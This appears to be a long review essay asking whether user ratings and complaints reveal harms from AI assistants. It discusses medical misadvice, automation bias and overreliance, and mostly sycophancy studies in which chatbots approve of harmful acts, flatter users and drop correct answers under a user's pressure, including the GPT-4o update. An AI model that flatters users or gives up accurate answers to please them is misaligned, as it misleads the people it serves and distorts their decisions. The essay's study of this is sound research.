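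Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming relevant conditions.

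Part of the trouble was that people left out symptoms the models needed, and part was that they had trouble spotting wrong suggestions. In an average conversation, the model suggested 2.21 conditions, and 34.0% of its suggestions were correct. The participants' final lists had 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so the participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. The models offered possibilities rather than one confident answer, which should have made it easier to be sceptical.

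One pair of conversations shows why a user might have nothing to report. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant couldn't see the first one's conversation, and this advice would have been sensible for a migraine. Another participant, explaining a decision, wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

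In a sample of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, some users caught an error and steered the model away from it, and one withheld a symptom to test what the model suggested. The study took place in 2024, and later models may ask better questions and make fewer errors. Fewer errors would mean less harm, but would also lower the positive predictive value of complaints unless users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

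### What would settle the point

None of these experiments gave people time to find out that an answer was wrong. Someone who holds the first view could reasonably reply that users find out later, when the recipe fails, the train turns out not to run on Sundays, or a pharmacist raises a concern. This is plausible for recipes and trains, but less so for advice whose results come late or have many possible causes, such as advice about a diet or a job application, and for answers that nobody ever checks.

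A better test would follow several hundred adults who use an ordinary assistant for their own questions over a month or two. Participants would mark any answer they thought was wrong, first on the day they received it and again at the end of the study, and explain why. Specialists would grade the same answers without seeing those marks. The researchers would send the specialists' verdicts to a randomly chosen half of the participants the next day, and to the other half only after the study. It would be unethical to withhold a correction that mattered to someone's health or savings, so the delayed group would have to be limited to low-stakes topics. If one answer in twenty were wrong, 2,000 graded answers in each group would contain about 100 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity.

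If people who had received no verdicts had marked most of the errors by the end, the first view would be right about confident errors, at least for everyday questions. A company could learn a lot by asking users again a few weeks later. If people without verdicts had marked only about one error in eight, as Shekar's participants did, while those with verdicts had marked nearly all of them, the reports would mainly repeat what the specialists had already found, and the company would do better to pay the specialists.

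## Can users tell when they rely on an assistant too much?

A user can rely on an assistant too much even when its answers are right. A programmer who lets it write every line may forget how to program, or may spend longer fixing its code than they would have spent writing their own. A thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it won't reveal this problem, and a company has to ask users about their own behaviour instead. Psychologists studied overreliance on machines, often in simulated cockpits, long before chatbots existed.

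### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. For example, a user might miss a bad clause in a contract because the assistant that reviewed it didn't flag the clause. In an error of commission, people follow the machine's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The man on the blood thinner made this kind of error if he took the ibuprofen without reading the leaflet in the box.

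In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students completed simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to respond. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

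Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

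Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Most of them could truthfully have said in a survey that the aid helped, but their answers would not have revealed the errors it caused.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions don't prevent it. In their explanation, checking a machine takes attention away from other work and rarely finds an error when the machine is nearly always right. Experts have often used reliable equipment for years, so they have had more opportunity to learn that checking is a waste of time, and telling them to stay alert doesn't undo that experience. People can also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, and would then honestly report that they had checked.

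### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They placed each image in a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
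|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists don't seem to have realised how often the AI's suggestions were wrong. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. A hospital that surveyed them would have concluded that the AI worked very well.

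The images may partly explain the fall in accuracy. The radiologists never read them without suggestions, so the 12 images with wrong suggestions could have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A real system would probably make fewer errors, so doctors would have fewer wrong suggestions to follow but also less reason to check for them.

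In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers with different levels of experience looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged 63% normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers judged 63% normal both times. This suggests expertise can protect people more than Parasuraman and Manzey's review implies, although nine readers are too few to be sure.

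The AI can also cause errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at these images, which fits the explanation about attention. A radiologist who barely looked at part of an image can't report what was there.

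### Feeling faster

Speed is easier to measure than most effects of an assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 experienced programmers run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmers could use AI for each task.

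The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The programmers recorded the times themselves, and those records showed that they had misjudged AI's effect. They could say how long a task had taken because they had just done it, but to say how much time AI had saved, they had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without it.

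The slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to small samples and gives a range from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, so AI may have made no difference. But even a 0.2% speedup is far below the 20% saving the programmers reported, so the evidence that they overestimated the benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

The slowdown is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers using newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. Either result could be due to chance, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI.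 Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated in July 2026 that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, though others at METR disagree.

METR still regards programmers' own estimates as unreliable. A programmer who said in early 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time was probably wrong. A year later, the same estimate might have been right or too low, even if the programmer had become no better at judging. If the estimate became correct only because the tools improved, the programmer may not notice when an update makes the tools worse.

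### Learning less

Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out what people have learned. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high school pupils in maths classes. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in the exam, after the AI was taken away. The version with safeguards avoided most of this harm. In surveys, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the version with safeguards thought it had improved their exam results, which it hadn't.

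An experiment at Anthropic found a similar loss but more accurate reports from users. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, participants knew a quiz was coming, so they had a reason to learn, but were also encouraged to work quickly.

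Scores in the AI group depended on how people used the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
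| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the differences in scores may partly reflect who chose each one. But the table suggests that "How much of the code did the AI write?" would be a poor question for detecting overreliance. Among people who let the AI write the code, those who then tried to understand it had the highest scores, and those who didn't had some of the lowest.

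The AI group correctly reported learning less than the other group. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. However, they filled in the survey after the quiz, which had probably just shown them the gaps. A survey before the quiz might have given a different result.

### Knowing how much the assistant decided

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, compared what students said about their reliance with what they did. In the study, 342 students in China answered 24 questions about reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. A second answered each question, consulted ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. A third did the same but had to answer three short questions before the final answer, such as what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. ChatGPT was right about two-thirds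 of the time.

Students who simply consulted ChatGPT got 72.4% of the answers right, compared with 65.8% for those working alone. Their average confidence was also higher, at 76.1 out of 100 compared with 68.4. Because their confidence rose about as much as their accuracy, they weren't much more overconfident than the others. But they couldn't tell which recommendations to reject, and accepted 62.4% of the wrong ones.

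After each question, students rated how much ChatGPT had influenced them. Without the reflection questions, these ratings correlated at only 0.24 with whether students had followed its advice, so the two measures shared about 6% of their variation. With the reflection questions, the correlation rose to 0.51, or about 26%. Students in that group also accepted fewer wrong recommendations (39.7%) while following most of the correct ones. The reflection questions added about 18 seconds to each task. They may have worked better than the instructions Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed because students had to answer them before every decision.

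The correlations need some caution because Ren's figures are inconsistent. Ren defines reliance as the share of final answers that matched ChatGPT's, and reports 59% for the group without reflection questions. But ChatGPT was right on 66% of that group's questions, and the students followed 62% of its wrong answers. To reach 72% accuracy, they must have matched ChatGPT on at least 81% of the questions. The 59% may instead be how often students changed their answers to match ChatGPT's, since Ren reports nearly the same figure for those changes.

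Ren also concludes that students underestimated their reliance, but this is hard to establish because a rating from 1 to 7 and a percentage of matching answers have no common unit. The comparison can show that one group's ratings were lower than another's, but not that the group underestimated its reliance.

After seeing the right answers, the students also judged what had caused their results. Those who weren't given reflection questions were more likely to credit themselves for successes and blame ChatGPT or the task for failures. If ordinary users do the same, they will exaggerate the assistant's part in failures when they complain, and those who succeed with its help won't realise how much they needed it.

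### Why people misjudge their own reliance

The missing comparison is probably the main reason. METR's programmers never did the same task twice, and their tasks took anywhere from minutes to hours, so a 20% difference was easy to miss. Larger effects should be easier to notice. One programmer in the follow-up said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The 20-hour figure is still a guess, but it would have to be at least ten times too high for AI to save no time.

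People may also mistake an easy task for a skill they have learned. In the Trio experiment, the typical programmer with AI ran into one error, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. The AI group also found the task easier. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned partly by solving those errors. If so, the assistant made the work more pleasant by removing a part that helped people learn. This can't fully explain overreliance, because Skitka's students found the flights equally difficult with and without the aid, and those who had it still missed events it didn't announce.

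People also don't notice that they have lost a skill until they need it. Someone who always has a reliable assistant might never find out, and arguably wouldn't be much worse off, but the loss matters when the assistant is unavailable or wrong. In the Trio quiz, the gap between the groups was largest on debugging, the skill a programmer needs to find mistakes in an assistant's code. Overreliance could therefore make users worse at noticing errors, and so reduce the number of complaints a company receives.

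### Low trust, same behaviour

Questions about trust wouldn't have revealed the overreliance in Skitka's experiment. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at 82% when it was 94%, but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Following an aid that is right 82% of the time makes sense for someone with no other information, but these students had instruments that they knew were always right.

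Doctors can also form the right judgement and then act against it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images, some with misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. When trainees classified an image correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. Someone who looked only at the classifications would have missed the AI's influence in these cases.

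Kopka and colleagues found with their trust scale that trust and reliance are only loosely related. The two do sometimes go together, as they did for the inexperienced radiologists who rated the AI 9 out of 10, but a company shouldn't treat low trust scores as evidence that its users are checking the answers.

### When people judge it well

Programmers' expectations about AI are somewhat informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analysed the follow-up data and estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall and 12% faster where programmers had predicted a substantial saving. This modest difference suggests that people may be better at judging where an assistant helps most than at judging how much it helps.

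METR also depends on this kind of judgement, despite its doubts about self-reports. It argues that the true speed-up is larger by assuming that the programmers and tasks missing from the study would have benefited more than average. Its evidence for this is mainly that the programmers expected it.

To tell whether they rely on an assistant too much, users need outside information, as they do with confident errors, but here it has to be about their own performance. Quick results don't always provide that. A crash shows a programmer that the assistant's code was wrong, but it doesn't show whether writing the code by hand would have been faster. METR's programmers got plenty of feedback on their code and still misjudged their speed. A quiz without AI does show people what they haven't learned, which may be why the Trio programmers' reports were more accurate.

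### What would settle the point

Most of these studies compare averages, but a company needs to know whether the people who say they rely too much are the ones who do. METR's first trial can't show this because each programmer did only about 15 tasks. The estimated slowdown for the whole group ranged from 2% to 39%, and the margin of error for one programmer would be roughly four times as wide.

A better study would follow several hundred people who use an assistant at work for six months. Researchers would choose at random which days each person worked without it, so they could compare that person's work with and without the assistant. Another group would work without it throughout, to account for skills fading for other reasons. Everyone would take a short test without AI each month. Before seeing any results, participants would estimate how much time the assistant had saved them and how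 well they would do on the test.

The tests would need careful design. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored far higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to AI. Researchers running the tests would also have to pay participants enough to keep them from dropping out or saving their favourite tasks for days when they could use AI, as METR's programmers might have done.

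If the users who expected to do badly on the tests were mostly those whose skills had declined, a questionnaire would be enough to find them. If users' estimates became accurate only after they saw a test result, a company would do better to offer them an occasional exercise without the assistant than to ask how dependent they feel.

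## Do agreeable assistants earn better ratings while doing harm?

People who rely too much on an assistant often don't notice that they do. Flattery is a harder test for user reports because people may notice it and like it. If any harmful behaviour earns an assistant better ratings, flattery should. For example, an assistant that tells someone they were right in a quarrel can please them and also make them less likely to apologise.

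### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, provides the best-known evidence. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the forum had said yes.

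On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. They approved of 47% of the harmful acts, with rates ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. For the advice requests, where the paper gives the difference as 48, people approved 39% of the time. The average model approved 87% of the time, according to the counts in the preprint, which is more than twice as often. Approving 48% more often than people would have meant a rate of only 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated the paper's phrase, which makes the gap sound much smaller than it was.

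These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority for both people and models. Across all replies to the advice requests, GPT-4o explicitly approved in 19% and people in 12%. The difference in explicit disapproval was larger, at 2% for GPT-4o and 19% for people. The models' approval rates are high mainly because they hardly ever objected.

### Surer of themselves and happier with the answer

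Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man visiting his brother at Christmas tells his parents that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either told the man he had done nothing wrong or called him inconsiderate.

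In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o in eight rounds of live chat. The chatbot had instructions either to approve or to disapprove of what they had done, and to be polite in both cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were after an agreeable reply than after a critical one. All scales had a maximum of 7, and every difference was statistically significant.

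| Question | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
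| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The published confidence intervals imply that quality ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. By that rough estimate, a company that used low ratings to detect the agreeable chatbot would do worse than guessing, with an area under the curve of about 0.41.

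Participants didn't seem to see the agreeable chatbot as biased either. Some praised it for guidance "free from bias". In written reflections, 7% of its users called the AI objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of the critical chatbot's users, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence, since more than 90% of participants didn't mention objectivity.

The first column of the table covers replies in a neutral style. When the reply sounded like a message from a close friend, agreement added almost nothing to trust in the adviser's morals, but it changed people's view of the dispute as much as it did in neutral replies. An assistant that disagrees may therefore earn better ratings if it is warm than if it is cold.

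### Agreeable compared with what?

The critical chatbot is the weak point of these experiments. The researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. For the live chat, they chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Users who gave the critical chatbot a low score may therefore have judged it correctly.

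The experiments also had no group that decided without AI. The agreeable chatbot may have made people more stubborn than they would have been alone, or the critical one may have made them more apologetic, or both. The results therefore can't show that the agreeable chatbot left anyone worse off than no chatbot would have. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their agreeable chatbot was at least realistic, since the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when given the same conversations.

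Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, participants decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

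The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. In this experiment, ratings fell as the advice got worse, which is what a company would want from ratings.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who use AI regularly expect some flattery and discount it. That may be easier when they ask how to invest than when they ask whether they hurt their sister-in-law. Some impersonal tasks also give less reassuring results. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reportedly found signs that, in a classic reasoning puzzle, AI strengthens confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that one is right.

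They also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

### Warnings that lower the ratings

One remedy is to tell people that the assistant may flatter them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the agreeable chatbot from the earlier live chat. Some saw no banner above the chat and others saw one that only identified the chatbot as AI, with no detectable difference between these two groups. The rest saw a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for half of them the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and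 well-being.

The table compares the two warnings with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of coming back | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (may be chance) | −0.09 (may be chance) |
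| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (may be chance) | −0.01 (may be chance) |

The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence about influence. The stronger warning reduced people's feeling of being in the right by 0.09, almost as much as it reduced perceived objectivity, but only the change in objectivity was statistically significant. The true reduction in feeling in the right could be as large as 0.20. The result for making amends is more certain, because the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.09 from the stronger warning.

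A company that added such a banner would probably see its trust scores fall slightly, even though the assistant was the same and its users were no more willing to apologise. The company might wrongly conclude that the assistant had got worse, or that users were now on their guard.

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the writer's morals 1.09 points more when they thought it was a person, but the reply influenced both groups equally. This again shows that trust scores can change while the assistant's effect on people stays the same.

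### More accurate but less liked

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four assistants made from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions, and the "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement. The mildly sycophantic version validated the user before raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic version agreed regardless of the facts.

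The researchers first tested the assistants on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one of the assistants. Another 198 people asked one of the assistants for feedback on two emails they had written.

| Result | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
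|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers still right after pressure | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions after which people were less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Average improvement in the email, out of 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In the policy discussions, people rated the objective assistant lower than the other three, by 0.7 to 0.8 points out of 5 on respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points on satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the baseline. The strongly sycophantic assistant, which gave up nearly all its right answers under pressure, scored about as well as the baseline.

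Naveed and Fain found a gap between ratings and accuracy, but they did not show that anyone was harmed. The assistants didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. Policy proposals have no right answer, so participants may never have seen the strongly sycophantic assistant abandon a fact, which would have given them a reason to rate it lower. The objective assistant was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement.

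People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective assistant than to the baseline, although the evidence for an overall difference between assistants was borderline. This result is harder to interpret because losing confidence could benefit someone who was too sure of themselves, and there was no way to tell from the study who was.

These ratings conflict less with the others than they first appear to. People marked down assistants that challenged them in both this study and the one by Cheng and colleagues. But neither Naveed and Fain nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic assistant higher than an ordinary one. A company that followed its ratings would have little reason to make its assistant more flattering and good reason not to make it more critical. If ordinary assistants already flatter people too much, ratings would help keep them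 that way.

### When people notice

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that challenged them. Talking to the validating chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed this chatbot because it validated them, and that the researchers warned of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

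This is a clear case of people enjoying a chatbot that made them surer of themselves. Whether it harmed them is debatable, since an extreme opinion can be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbots in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

Programming gives a firmer measure of harm, because code either works or doesn't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices debug machine-learning models with the help of either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic one reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse. Most said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, yet some of their ratings favoured the less sycophantic chatbot. They may have sensed that something was unhelpful without knowing what.

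People can judge an assistant much better when they can check its answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people answered factual questions using either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic, and could verify what it told them. Those with the sycophantic version both reported less trust in it and showed less trust when they could choose whether to keep using it.

The form of flattery also affects whether users trust an assistant. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. People became suspicious when it complimented them and also changed its opinion to match theirs. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, they often found it more authentic. Users may therefore complain about an assistant that praises them but not about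 one that just adopts their opinions, even though the second could be worse for them.

It can help to ask a better question, about what the chatbot did. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight statements for this, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions or flattered them excessively. When people read other users' conversations and rated the chatbots on these statements, highly sycophantic chatbots scored about 2.3 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, which corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.95.

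That is far better than the quality ratings in the live chat, but the comparison makes the questionnaire look better than it is. Its raters were bystanders with no stake in the dispute, and the two kinds of chatbot had instructions to behave very differently. The scale also measures sycophancy, not its effects on users. Still, the result supports the third view, since people who might have enjoyed the flattery had it been directed at them could describe it accurately when asked.

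### What happened with GPT-4o

The most famous case of flattery in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Some expert testers had doubts, but the company released it because users had liked the new version in a small A/B test against the old one.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it chose the numbers.

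Once everyone had the update, users began posting screenshots of ChatGPT's extravagant praise online. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every chat, and on Monday it started to restore the old version. In its two posts about the episode, OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its internal signals, but the complaints were quick and accurate.

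People who distrust ratings can say that in this episode a harmful version passed because users liked it, while people who trust users can say that users exposed within days a problem the company's tests had missed. The two groups are talking about different kinds of report. An A/B test averages everyone's reactions, so a strong objection from a few people can disappear if many others are mildly pleased, whereas a complaint comes with a reason and an example.

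Public complaints also let users compare the responses they received. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't tell from one chat whether the praise is deserved, but they can see that it's unreliable once they learn that many people with worse plans got the same praise.

But complaints seem to have worked because the change was sudden and rather ridiculous. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, well before the update. When it took a side in reply to a request for advice, it approved of the user 91% of the time, and OpenAI never had to withdraw it. Users had apparently got used to that much flattery, but they noticed when it increased.

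Not everyone who noticed the flattery objected to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found positive feelings about it in roughly 10% of them. One user wrote that the flattery had left them "deeply convinced" a project would succeed, and that they regretted trusting ChatGPT. This is a useful report of harm, but the user could write it only after the project had gone wrong.

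### Intentions, habits and comfort

These results leave room to doubt that agreeable assistants do much damage. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and people often fail to act on their intentions. The messages participants wrote are closer to behaviour, but nobody sent them. In the live chat, where people discussed their own lives, the effect on willingness to make amends was about a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than in the imagined disputes. A good night's sleep or a call from the other person might easily outweigh it.

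The effect of a single chat could also fade by the next morning, or it could build up in someone who asks an assistant about every argument they have. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied effects over time, and their main result is their title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. When they let people choose between styles of AI response, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. These findings make a lasting effect more plausible, although people can find human company less satisfying without their friendships breaking down.

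The hardest objection to answer is that validation can help. Some people blame themselves too much, and someone leaving a controlling partner may need to hear that they have nothing to apologise for. The critical chatbot in the live chat would have told that person they were in the wrong. In the online discussions of ChatGPT, one user who claimed experience as a mental health professional defended its affirming style. When validation helps, a high rating would be accurate, and a company that trained its assistant to disagree more might hurt the people who needed support.

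However, *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, argues that feeling understood can draw a person further into a false belief, whatever the chatbot is validating. A person leaving a controlling partner and a person developing a delusion might both give the conversation five stars. Both ratings would accurately reflect the comfort they felt, but the company could not use them to identify which person needed help.

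### A trial with both people in the quarrel

In the experiments on personal conflict, researchers heard from only one side. A better trial would recruit pairs of people, such as flatmates or siblings, who are in a current, fairly minor dispute, and exclude any pair with signs of abuse. Both people would describe the dispute before either used AI. A panel would read the two accounts and judge who, if anyone, owed an apology, so the researchers wouldn't have to assume that apologising is always good.

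The researchers would then randomly assign one person from each pair to an ordinary assistant, a more agreeable one, a warm but critical one or no assistant. That person would rate the chat immediately and again after eight weeks. At eight weeks, the researchers would also ask the other person, who would not have seen the chat, whether they had received an apology and whether the two were on good terms. With 400 pairs in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reconciliation from 50% to 40%.

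Suppose the ordinary assistant led to fewer deserved apologies than no assistant, and the people who failed to apologise rated it highest. Ratings would then reward harm in personal disputes, and a company should stop counting them as evidence of good advice. If those people had lowered their ratings by the eighth week, asking for ratings again later would solve much of the problem. If people with the ordinary assistant reconciled as often as those with none, the higher ratings for agreeable answers would mostly reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that always says they are wrong.

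## Do harms show up in reports given later?

A user may like an angry message the assistant wrote for them, then regret sending it days later when they have had no answer. A report made at that point could catch harm that the user's first rating missed, provided the user had noticed it by then. The largest study of real conversations suggests that people come to regret some kinds of harm and never recognise others.

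### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for three ways an assistant can lead people astray. In an example from Anthropic, a user having trouble in a relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If Claude tells them to put protecting themselves before talking to their partner, that advice may displace values they really hold. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and they send it unchanged, they may be doing something they wouldn't have done on their own.

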